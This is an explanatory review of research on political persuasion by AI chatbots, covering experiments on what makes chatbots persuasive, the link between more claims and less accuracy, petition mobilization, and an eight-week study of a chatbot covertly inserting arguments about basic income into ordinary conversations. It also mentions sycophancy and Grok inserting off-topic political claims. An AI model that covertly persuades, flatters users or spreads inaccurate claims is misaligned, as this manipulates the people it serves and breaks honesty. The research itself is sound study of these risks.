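# AI persuasion at scale, political sincerity and self-deception

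## What persuasion, sincerity and self-deception mean here

Automated persuasion is the use of software to change what people believe or do. Its main tool at present is the chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language and can argue for a policy or a candidate. Other software analyzes the speaker. Affect detection infers a person's feelings from their face, voice, words or bodily signals, and sincerity detection infers whether a person believes what they are saying. These technologies matter to politics because citizens mostly act on statements they cannot check themselves.

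How far does automated persuasion change political beliefs and public debate? *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversation in which a chatbot asked a participant whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower fees that state colleges charge to residents. The participant thought the money should go to people who had followed the law. The chatbot called that admirable, pointed out that many of these students have no legal path to follow, and asked whether the participant would like to hear why. The participant said yes. Whether such conversations would change the result of an election depends on how many people would start one, how many of them would change their minds, and how long the change would last.

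Effective detection of feeling and sincerity could make people more honest, or it could make them better at believing what suits them. For example, a candidate might say on television that her party's housing law lowered rents, even though she has seen the figures and privately thinks the law raised them. If every viewer's phone could show whether she believed what she said, she could stop saying it. Or she could spend a few months reading only favorable analyses until she did believe it, and the phones would then show that she was sincere.

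### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. They distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. They treat deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. Coercion is a different kind of influence because it acts on a person's options. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) defines it as changing someone's incentives by threatening and imposing costs. For example, a campaigner who shows a tenant rent figures is persuading rationally if the figures are real and manipulating if they are invented. A landlord who threatens to evict the tenant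 over a vote is using coercion, and the tenant may obey without changing any opinions.

The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three families. Some philosophers think that manipulation bypasses reason, often by staying hidden. Others see it as trickery that plants a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason. A third group sees it as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging or guilt-tripping. Each idea misses cases that the others cover. For instance, defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out nagging, which people notice.

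The disagreement over what counts as manipulation has practical consequences for chatbots. An owner might secretly tell a chatbot to favour a policy, and the chatbot might do so using only true statements. This is clearly manipulation if the term means hidden influence, but if it means trickery, the answer depends on whether one-sided emphasis counts as trickery.

Experiments can largely avoid this dispute because they measure whether people's beliefs or actions changed, regardless of the method used. Scalable persuasion means any attempt, fair or unfair, to change people's beliefs or actions, if software can repeat the attempt for very many people at little extra cost per person. Researchers need to measure beliefs and actions separately. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes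 and their effects on behaviour such as signing a petition, so a chatbot that shifts opinions well may be poor at getting signatures.

### What automation changes

The obvious change is price. Chen and colleagues spent about five cents on computing per conversation, though advertising or payments to participants raised the total to between $2.39 and $3.68. About a month after a persuasive conversation, support for the policy was still roughly 5 percentage points higher, a net gain of one supporter for every twenty conversations. At that rate, each persuaded voter cost $48 with the cheapest recruiting method and $74 with the most expensive.

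Their comparison of the chatbot with ordinary video advertising is unreliable. They estimate that advertising costs $100 per voter won, which makes the chatbot look cheap, but they assume that a real advertisement keeps 1% of the effect it has in a survey while the chatbot keeps all of its effect. The median expert they consulted put the advertisement's share at 14%, which would lower its cost to about $7 per voter won.

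Software also removes the limit on how many conversations one persuader can hold. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A company can run that many at once with AI if it can find enough people willing to talk, but they are scarce. When Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a chat, 8,253 users saw the advertisement and 73 of them wrote at least two messages.

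Another difference is patience. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite competitive debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. Conversations with the AI lasted 6.5 turns on average, against 4.7 for debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI slowed to the debaters' pace still kept people talking for 6.4 turns, so speed does not explain why the AI conversations were longer.

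Central control may matter more than any of these. A party with thousands of canvassers has to train them, and some will improvise or refuse. Whoever runs a chatbot can write one set of instructions that applies to every conversation. In a clumsy example from May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Hackenburg and colleagues point to a less visible form of control, in which suppliers decide which positions their models will and won't argue for. Suppliers would keep that power even if everyone had equal access to the models.

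A chatbot can also affect beliefs without being told to argue for anything. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, and it probably strengthens the opinions the user already holds.

### Sincerity, accuracy and lies

A statement is sincere if the speaker believes it and accurate if it matches the facts. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made so that others will believe it. This is close to the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) describes as the most widely accepted. Under this definition, a lie can be true. The encyclopedia gives an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", in which a prisoner under interrogation tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He is sure the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there.

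The candidate's sentence, "our law lowered rents", can fall into any of four places.

| Combination | What she believes the law did | What the law did | Name for the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and true | Lowered rents | Lowered rents | Truthful statement |
| Sincere and false | Lowered rents | Raised rents | Honest error, or self-deception |
| Insincere and true | Raised rents | Lowered rents | A lie that happens to be true |
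| Insincere and false | Raised rents | Raised rents | Ordinary lie |

Honest error and self-deception share a row because they differ only in how the belief came about. Self-deception is forming or keeping a belief against the evidence one has because the belief is useful or pleasant. The candidate made an honest error if the statistics office gave her a wrong table, but she deceived herself if she had the right table and talked herself out of believing it because it would have ruined her speech. *Self-Deception* (Van Leeuwen, 2013) gives the everyday example of a businesswoman who sees the signs that her firm is failing, maintains that things are picking up, and takes out a loan.

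The philosopher Alfred Mele and the psychologist Steven Pinker disagree about whether a self-deceiver must also hold the true belief. On Mele's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out, she need not. It is enough that her wishes bias how she handles the evidence, that the evidence she has points against what she believes, and that she consciously sees a significant chance of being wrong. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, reserves the term for a mind with two representations, one accurate and one distorted, in which the part with the accurate one controls what the other part gets to see. The disagreement matters for sincerity detection because a good enough machine might find the hidden accurate belief that Pinker's account requires, while on Mele's account there may be no such belief to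 find.

The table leaves out two things. One is misleading people with the truth. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill for two weeks. Her answer is sincere and true, but she gives it to deceive John, because she went out with her former boyfriend the night before.

The other is care, the trouble a person takes to get things right, which the philosopher Bernard Williams called the virtue of "accuracy". *Self-Deception about Truthfulness* (Sleat, 2021) applies this idea to a political example. A British voter opposes leaving the European Union and is convinced that he weighed the evidence impartially. But he took his facts from newspapers and politicians on his own side, and blocked the friends who disagreed. Sleat grants, for the sake of argument, that the voter is right about the European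 Union. The voter is sincere both about that and about his own impartiality, but he is wrong about his impartiality.

### Trivers's hypothesis and two predictions

In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others without showing signs of lying. Where animals gain by deceiving one another, natural selection favours those that can spot deceit. A conscious liar risks exposure through small signs of knowing the truth, so selection should next favour deceivers who keep some of the facts, and some of their own motives, out of their conscious minds. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) added that self-deceivers also avoid the mental effort that lying usually takes, and may face milder retaliation if the deception is discovered.

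Pinker admires the idea but argues that it works only when there is an audience to fool. Someone who wants more courage for a risky venture would do better to knowingly accept worse odds than to misjudge them, because a false belief also spoils every other decision that relies on it. In politics there is an audience, and a false belief does little harm to the person who holds it. Hanson (2009), in *Enhancing our truth orientation*, compares beliefs to clothes, which people choose for protection in harsh weather and for looks in mild weather. A single voter's opinion of a housing law has almost no effect on that voter's own rent, so the voter can choose the opinion largely for how it looks.

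There are two conflicting predictions about what people will do if a good detector makes lying risky. One is that they will tell the truth. The other is that they will come to believe what they would otherwise have lied about, which researchers can test on debaters who have to argue for an assigned side. Lies become less frequent under both predictions, so counting them cannot show which is right. The predictions differ on whether people's statements become more accurate. Under the first, the candidate admits that rents rose. Under the second, she comes to believe her false claim, which moves her from the bottom row of the table to the second row, and voters hear the same claim as before while the detector indicates that she is sincere.

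Real detectors also make mistakes, and how likely a positive result is to be correct depends on the base rate, meaning how common lying is among the cases judged.

### Preference falsification

Ordinary citizens are insincere about politics too. According to doc.surf's *Preference falsification*, the economist and political scientist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" in a 1987 article, "Chameleon voters and public choice". It means stating in public a political view one does not hold in private. Kuran's book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, contrasts the preference a person conveys to others with the one that person would express without social pressure. When many people hide the same view, each of them sees a public that seems to disagree, and a policy that most people dislike can look popular. One of Kuran's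 main cases is the abrupt collapse of the communist regimes in Eastern Europe.

Econlib reports interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, of whom 88% said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did. The students were asked whether they had ever done this, so the figure doesn't measure how often they pretend. It would include a student who did it only once, in a minor way.

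Preference falsification complicates both main questions. A sincerity detector would expose citizens who hide their views out of fear as well as dishonest candidates. A persuasion experiment records what people tell a researcher, and their answers may change because they have become more willing to say what they already thought. One remedy is the list experiment, in which respondents report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones.

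### How experiments report effects

Suppose a campaign invites 1,000 of 2,000 voters, chosen at random, to talk to a chatbot that defends the housing law. Afterwards, 43% of the invited voters support the law, compared with 40% of the others. The effect is the difference between these percentages, which is 3 percentage points.

The 3 points are the difference between everyone invited and everyone left alone, even though only half of the invited voters opened the chat. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, including those it never reached. It measures what the campaign achieves by sending invitations. Dividing the 3 points by the share who opened the chat, 0.5, gives an effect of 6 points on those who talked. This calculation is sound only if the invitation had no effect on the people who ignored it and nobody in the other group used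 the chatbot.

Many surveys ask people how much they agree with a statement, say from 1 to 5. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the answers are spread, and researchers divide effects by it so they can compare surveys that use different scales. If the answers have an SD of 1.2 and a chatbot raises the average from 3.0 to 3.3, the effect is 0.3 divided by 1.2, or 0.25 SD.

There is no fixed rate for converting SDs into percentage points. Velez and colleagues tested arguments about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. One openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, and weeks of covert argument moved them by 0.034 SD. Measured as votes on a specific proposal, the effects were 21 points and 1 point. The conversion depends on how many people were close to the line between neutral and in favour. The 1-point estimate is also imprecise,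 with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Both covert figures are intention-to-treat effects, meaning they average over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, whether or not they met its arguments. Assignment raised the share of people who met the arguments by 51 points, and dividing 0.034 SD by that share gives about 0.068 SD.

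"Points" can also mean points on an answer scale. Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, meaning that average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 ended up 4.6 points higher with AI than with the debaters. A few listeners may have moved a lot, or many may have moved a little, so the average doesn't show what share changed sides.

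## What makes a chatbot persuasive: the British experiments

The largest study of what makes a chatbot persuasive ran in Britain from December 2024 to May 2025 and appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models (the programs that write a chatbot's replies) argue for 707 positions on British politics. They varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the listener, to see how much each added to its persuasiveness. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

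The paper reports 76,977 participants, counting people once for each of the three experiments they joined. The number of different people was 42,357.

### How the experiments worked

Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. Each passed a short writing test, read a consent form explaining that the study might involve talking to an AI model, and gave some personal details. The software then picked a political position at random. The participant answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box.

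Participants then talked with a model instructed to win them over to the position. Random assignment determined the model, the persuasion strategy in its instructions and whether it received information about the participant. Participants had to complete at least two exchanges to earn their fee and could continue for up to ten. On average, they completed seven exchanges in nine minutes. They then answered the same three questions again.

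A control group answered the questions without having a persuasive conversation. A model's effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers afterwards, in points on the 0-to-100 scale.

Ten of the positions came from YouGov polls. The researchers built the other 697 from YouGov's list of topics and from suggestions by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote two liberal and two conservative positions for each subject it covered. Most persuasion experiments use a handful of issues, so their results may depend on which ones the researchers chose, but this is much less of a concern with 707 positions.

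Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by a model instead of talking to it. The messages moved opinion by 6 to 7 points. Conversations moved it by about 3 points more with GPT-4o and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5. This conflicts with *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which found in two American studies that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Those studies were smaller, and a small study can easily miss a difference of 3 points.

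### Size, training, instructions and personal data

Researchers measure a model's size by the computation used in its basic training. Each tenfold increase in computation added 1.6 points of persuasion. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues had given identical conversational training, the gain was 1.8 points. The pattern did not hold among commercial models, whose makers refine them in different and undisclosed ways. There the gain was 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 1.9.

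The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger models. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is about the same size as the March version, moved opinion by only 8.6 points. A direct comparison put the gap between the two versions at 3.5 points. The researchers estimate that building a model with a hundred times more computation would add only 3.2 points. OpenAI's refinements between August and March therefore increased persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computation would have, and nothing in the paper suggests that they were intended to make the model more persuasive.

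Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade, using two methods. One was to train a model further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, so that it would imitate them. This added 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. For the other method, they trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. With freely downloadable models, this added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3.

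The benefit was most striking in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Hackenburg and colleagues report in their preprint that its persuasive effect rose from roughly 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The paper's headline figure, that training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, probably comes from this result. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average from the judge, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice between them to matter much.

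So a group that no AI company would serve could still get a persuasive chatbot by downloading a small model and adding a judge. But training the judge took tens of thousands of conversations, with people's opinions measured before and after. Few campaigns are likely to have that much data, so most would probably need somebody to publish a trained judge.

Changing the instructions is far easier. The basic instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can", produced an effect of 8.3 points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, an increase of 27%. The second-best instruction added 1.4 points. Two well-known techniques, deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's own views at length, and moral reframing, which ties a policy to values the listener already holds, did worse than the basic instruction. These results don't show that the techniques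 fail when people use them, because a listener may care about being heard by a canvasser but not by a program.

Using personal data made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive, adding 0.4 points on average and no more than 1 point with any method. The researchers tried three methods, ranging from adding the participant's opening views to the instructions to training the judge on age, education, party and political knowledge. These results suggest that, at least for chatbots, people exaggerate the danger of targeted political messages, which many came to fear after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica's alleged role in the votes of 2016. However, every chatbot in the study could respond to what the participant typed, so the 0.4 points measure what a profile adds to a conversation that is already somewhat personal.

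### Why the number of claims matters

Hackenburg and colleagues think much of this depends on how many checkable claims a model makes, such as "Rents in the city fell by 4% last year" rather than "families deserve a decent home". GPT-4o extracted the claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search scored each one for accuracy from 0 to 100. Professional fact-checkers reviewed a sample. Their claim counts correlated with the model's at 0.87 and their accuracy scores at 0.84, where 1 is the maximum.

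Models made the most claims when instructed to use facts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under that instruction, compared with fewer than 10 under others. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight instructions to compare, its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, and for 75% among commercial models.

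This evidence is weak in one respect, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots' instructions, not the number of claims they made. A chatbot told to use facts may also sound more confident, write more or flatter less, and any of these could explain its persuasiveness. The later contest with debaters and canvassers came closer to a direct test. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its 4.1-point lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. Listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned dropped by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood dropped by about 7. The limit also reduced the number of words, but in an analysis that included both, the number of claims was more closely tied to persuasion.

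The coaching results fit the same explanation. Debaters who had studied the AI's methods made 1.6 more claims per conversation than before. At 0.3 points per claim, we would expect a gain of about half a point. The measured gain was 1 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

It is still unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. People might also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. If so, they would be responding to the number of reasons without judging their quality, and the chatbot would be closer to manipulation than its factual manner suggests.

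Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found evidence against the whole account. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, they gave the same instruction about facts to seven newer models. Their two experiments had 19,145 American participants and covered two issues, the minimum wage and college fees for undocumented immigrants. Overall, the instruction made no difference. It cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17 percentage points to 13, and that of GPT-5 from 20 to 11. It increased the effects of Claude and Grok by up to 3 points, which is within the margin of error. The decreases for OpenAI's models are harder to attribute to chance because they appeared in both experiments.

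Chen and colleagues then had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Heavier use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people's views shifted. The strongest predictor was urging the listener to do something outside the chat, such as calling a state representative, which GPT-5 did often when it wasn't instructed to use facts. This is weak evidence about what causes persuasion, since a chatbot may suggest a phone call only after the listener has been persuaded. The rating also measured how prominent the evidence was, on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than the number of claims.

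The number of claims probably explains most of the AI's lead over human persuaders, who cannot type nearly as fast. It is less useful for predicting which of two recent models will persuade more, and anyone who tells a model to use more facts should test whether that makes it more persuasive.

### More persuasive and less accurate

The models' claims averaged 77 out of 100 for accuracy, and 81% scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

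| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Judge that picks the most persuasive draft (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Extra training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not distinguishable from zero | +4.9 |
| Telling a large Llama model to invent facts | −0.7, not distinguishable from zero | −2.5 |

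The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. Under it, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Newer models were not always more accurate. The share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older.

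The last row of the table helps to show which way the cause runs. If falsehoods were what persuaded people, a model with orders to invent facts should have done better, and it did no better. Nor did inaccurate claims add anything to persuasion once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. The likelier explanation is that a model under pressure to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of good ones. (The test of invention was a mild one, since the order raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.)

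This means a campaign can spread falsehoods without intending to. Its staff might, in good faith, instruct a chatbot to give as much evidence as possible, and get one that is wrong more than a third of the time. To see how inaccurate the most persuasive chatbots could be, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, training, instructions and personal data. Those conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation in the study contained 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

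In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Someone who picks up a false figure about rents this way and repeats it to a neighbour is sincere, so a sincerity detector would not flag them.

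### How far opinions moved, and for how long

The average conversation in the *Science* study moved opinion by 9.4 points. The 500 conversations with the strongest combinations moved it by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the later contest with human persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh, after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

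Critics can object to all such experiments that participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly to be polite. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that politeness is unlikely to last for months. This is a good defence of the 1.9 points but a weaker one of the other 11, since some of the effect that disappeared may have been politeness.

People's views of well-known politicians are harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues, which *Nature* published in the same month as the British study. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The researchers instructed the model to be respectful, keep to facts and fit its arguments to the participant's stated preferences. It moved people 2 to 3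 points towards its candidate on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of that shift remained a month later. The researchers ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland around the 2025 national elections.

They also tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, and the effect exceeded 10 points. It was probably larger because most voters had heard a great deal about Trump and Harris but very little about psychedelics. If so, chatbots can sway voters more in referendums and obscure local contests than in a presidential race.

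In other ways the results resemble the British ones. Specific evidence and examples made the models more persuasive, and arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. The chatbots also had more success with a candidate's opponents than with existing supporters. Most of their claims were accurate, but in every country those for right-leaning candidates were less accurate than those for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models contain fewer facts useful to the right, or at least that their knowledge is uneven. Whatever the reason, rival campaigns could give a model the same instructions to be honest and still send out different amounts of misinformation.

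Vargiu and Nai compare the shift of 2 to 3 points with the effect of political advertising, which they estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two figures measure different things, because a committed Harris voter who moves from 95 to 92 on the scale still votes for Harris.

Chen, Kalla and Le made a fairer comparison by showing campaign advertisements to some of their own participants. On college fees for immigrants, chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, and a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots moved 14% of people and the advertisement about 6%. The advertisement figure is less certain because a survey fault left the video blank, and the researchers instead used a result from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. In that 2025 study, they found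 no difference between advertisements and a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer models seem more persuasive, with Claude consistently the strongest and Grok the weakest.

The chatbots had more time, however. In a typical conversation of seven turns, the chatbot wrote more than 600 words, far more argument than any campaign video of under a minute contains. The audiences for both were paid to watch or reply.

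### Getting people to sign

Campaigns usually want people to act as well as change their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (April 2026) describes two British experiments in which 14,779 people could sign real petitions. Some participants talked to a model about one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the model to get a signature without revealing that it was trying to persuade. A control group talked to a model about a neutral subject such as recycling. Afterwards, everyone could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address, which required them to accept emails from the organization. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

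Talking to the persuasive model raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used strategies designed to produce action, which may explain the larger effect, but it also used newer models and two different petitions.

The kinds of conversation that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the correlation between their effects on support for the petition and on signing it was 0.05. The second compared eight strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, but both are imprecise. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.05 across 15 cases has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the first experiment was too small to rule out a moderate link.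 The correlations also compare conditions, not individuals, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the people who signed.

Better evidence comes from what happened when the models concentrated on facts about the issue. In the first experiment, this raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for a random selection of other instructions, but it raised signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the other instructions. In the second experiment, facts were again among the best ways to change attitudes, but they raised signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them from a shared value to a stated intention and then to a pledge raised it by 20.6. A model free to mix all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points.

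The two effects also seem to occur mostly in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among participants who did not support the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. The researchers checked whether supporters' attitudes changed less because they were already at the top of the scale, and found that this did not explain the pattern. They had not planned the analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but the pattern fits the distinction political scientists draw between persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters.

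Suppose a tenants' group delivers 10,000 signatures in defence of the housing law, and its chatbot is responsible for 2,000 of them. If the British pattern holds, most of those 2,000 people signed sincerely, because they were already on the group's side, but would not have got round to it without the chatbot. A minister who receives the petition could therefore overestimate how many people the group has won over.

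A petition signature is weaker evidence of how strongly someone holds a view when a chatbot has spent seven minutes helping them plan to sign. People who find and sign a petition on their own initiative show that they cared enough to make the effort. A sincerity detector would not help the minister, because it would only confirm that the signers believe in the cause.

A missing signature is also hard to interpret. A chatbot that argues from facts may persuade some opponents who then sign nothing. If the tenants' group judged its chatbots by signatures alone, it would probably drop the one that had changed the most minds.

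To matter, an effect on opinion also has to last longer than an effect on action. A change of opinion in June must last until November to affect an election that month, but signing a petition or donating takes only a few minutes of willingness, and the signature or donation remains afterwards. In the contest with professional canvassers, participants could give away some or all of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift to Save the Children by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. The charity kept that money, although about four and a half months later neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

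### Participants were paid to pay attention

All of these results come from paid participants. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants could have left after two exchanges with full pay but stayed for seven, which suggests some real interest. But they had already started a paid task, and few of them would otherwise have talked to a chatbot about rail fares or defence spending.

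The researchers write that it is unclear how far people will sustain demanding political conversations outside a survey, and the petition study includes the same warning. The long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may also be the ones people are least willing to have.

When Chen and colleagues advertised a chat on Meta's platforms, fewer than 1% of the users who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages. If the chatbot had moved those who did by 10 points each, the average movement among everyone who saw the advertisement would have been less than 0.1 points. The true figure could be higher or lower, since people who volunteer for a political argument may be unusually open to persuasion or unusually set in their views.

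Paying participants is a bigger problem for comparing chatbots with advertising than for comparing one chatbot with another. If facts persuade paid participants better than stories do, they probably persuade volunteers better too. But an advertisement can reach people who never asked to see it, while a chatbot needs people to reply. A campaign could avoid this problem by reaching people through a chatbot they already use for other things, though its arguments would then have to fit into conversations about something else.

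## Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion by a chatbot on 3,160 American voters. They built a general-purpose assistant, gave people a month to get used to it, and then had it slip arguments about a universal basic income into ordinary conversations for eight weeks. Their experiment comes much closer than a survey to the situation many people fear, in which the owner of a popular chatbot quietly tries to change its users' politics.

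### The assistant and its hidden instruction

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand completed the first survey and signed up. About three-quarters of those in the final experiment lived in California, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans three to one.

The assistant worked much like ChatGPT. It could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, and people who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences from it. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use it for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. Familiarity might make a chatbot more persuasive, and survey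 experiments miss this because their participants have not used the chatbot before.

The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant began to argue covertly. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant as a control group. The remaining 632 also kept the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in a survey, while everyone else chatted about autumn. Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

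In the covert group, the assistant argued against the participant's initial view of basic income. It had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations that already touched on subjects like jobs, taxes or poverty, and to add one or two sentences making its case. It could do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no opening came up. A second model checked whether each insertion sounded natural, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced. For example, someone who asked how to cope with a rent increase might get advice on budgeting, followed by a remark that a regular payment to everyone would give tenants a cushion.

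Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it should have been an easy subject on which to persuade people. American politicians rarely discuss it, so few voters have firm opinions about it, and it is relevant to everyday worries about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

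### Too few openings

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see basic income mentioned at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. So they added an economic news story to each user's daily digest and put suggestions for conversations about money or the economy on the home page. All three groups saw these additions, which kept the comparison fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. Without the changes, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks.

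Even the people the assistant reached heard little from it about basic income. It brought up the subject in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, usually in about 50 words, and didn't always argue for its assigned side when it did. By an automatic count, the assistant argued its assigned side in an average of only 1.2 conversations per participant over the eight weeks.

Arguments against basic income were harder to fit in than arguments for it. Before arguing against the policy, the assistant often had to introduce it and concede its benefits. It may therefore be easier for a covert campaign to promote an unfamiliar policy than to attack one.

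Other subjects would have offered even fewer chances. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, but immigration in only 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would mention abortion about once every five years.

Chen and colleagues follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps: a voter has to receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments guarantee that people receive the message, but the covert assistant failed to get its message to four people in ten, even after the researchers had redesigned the platform to help.

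### What eight weeks changed

| | Eight covert weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes to basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same effect on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month (yes or no) | 1 percentage point, not distinguishable from zero | 21 percentage points |
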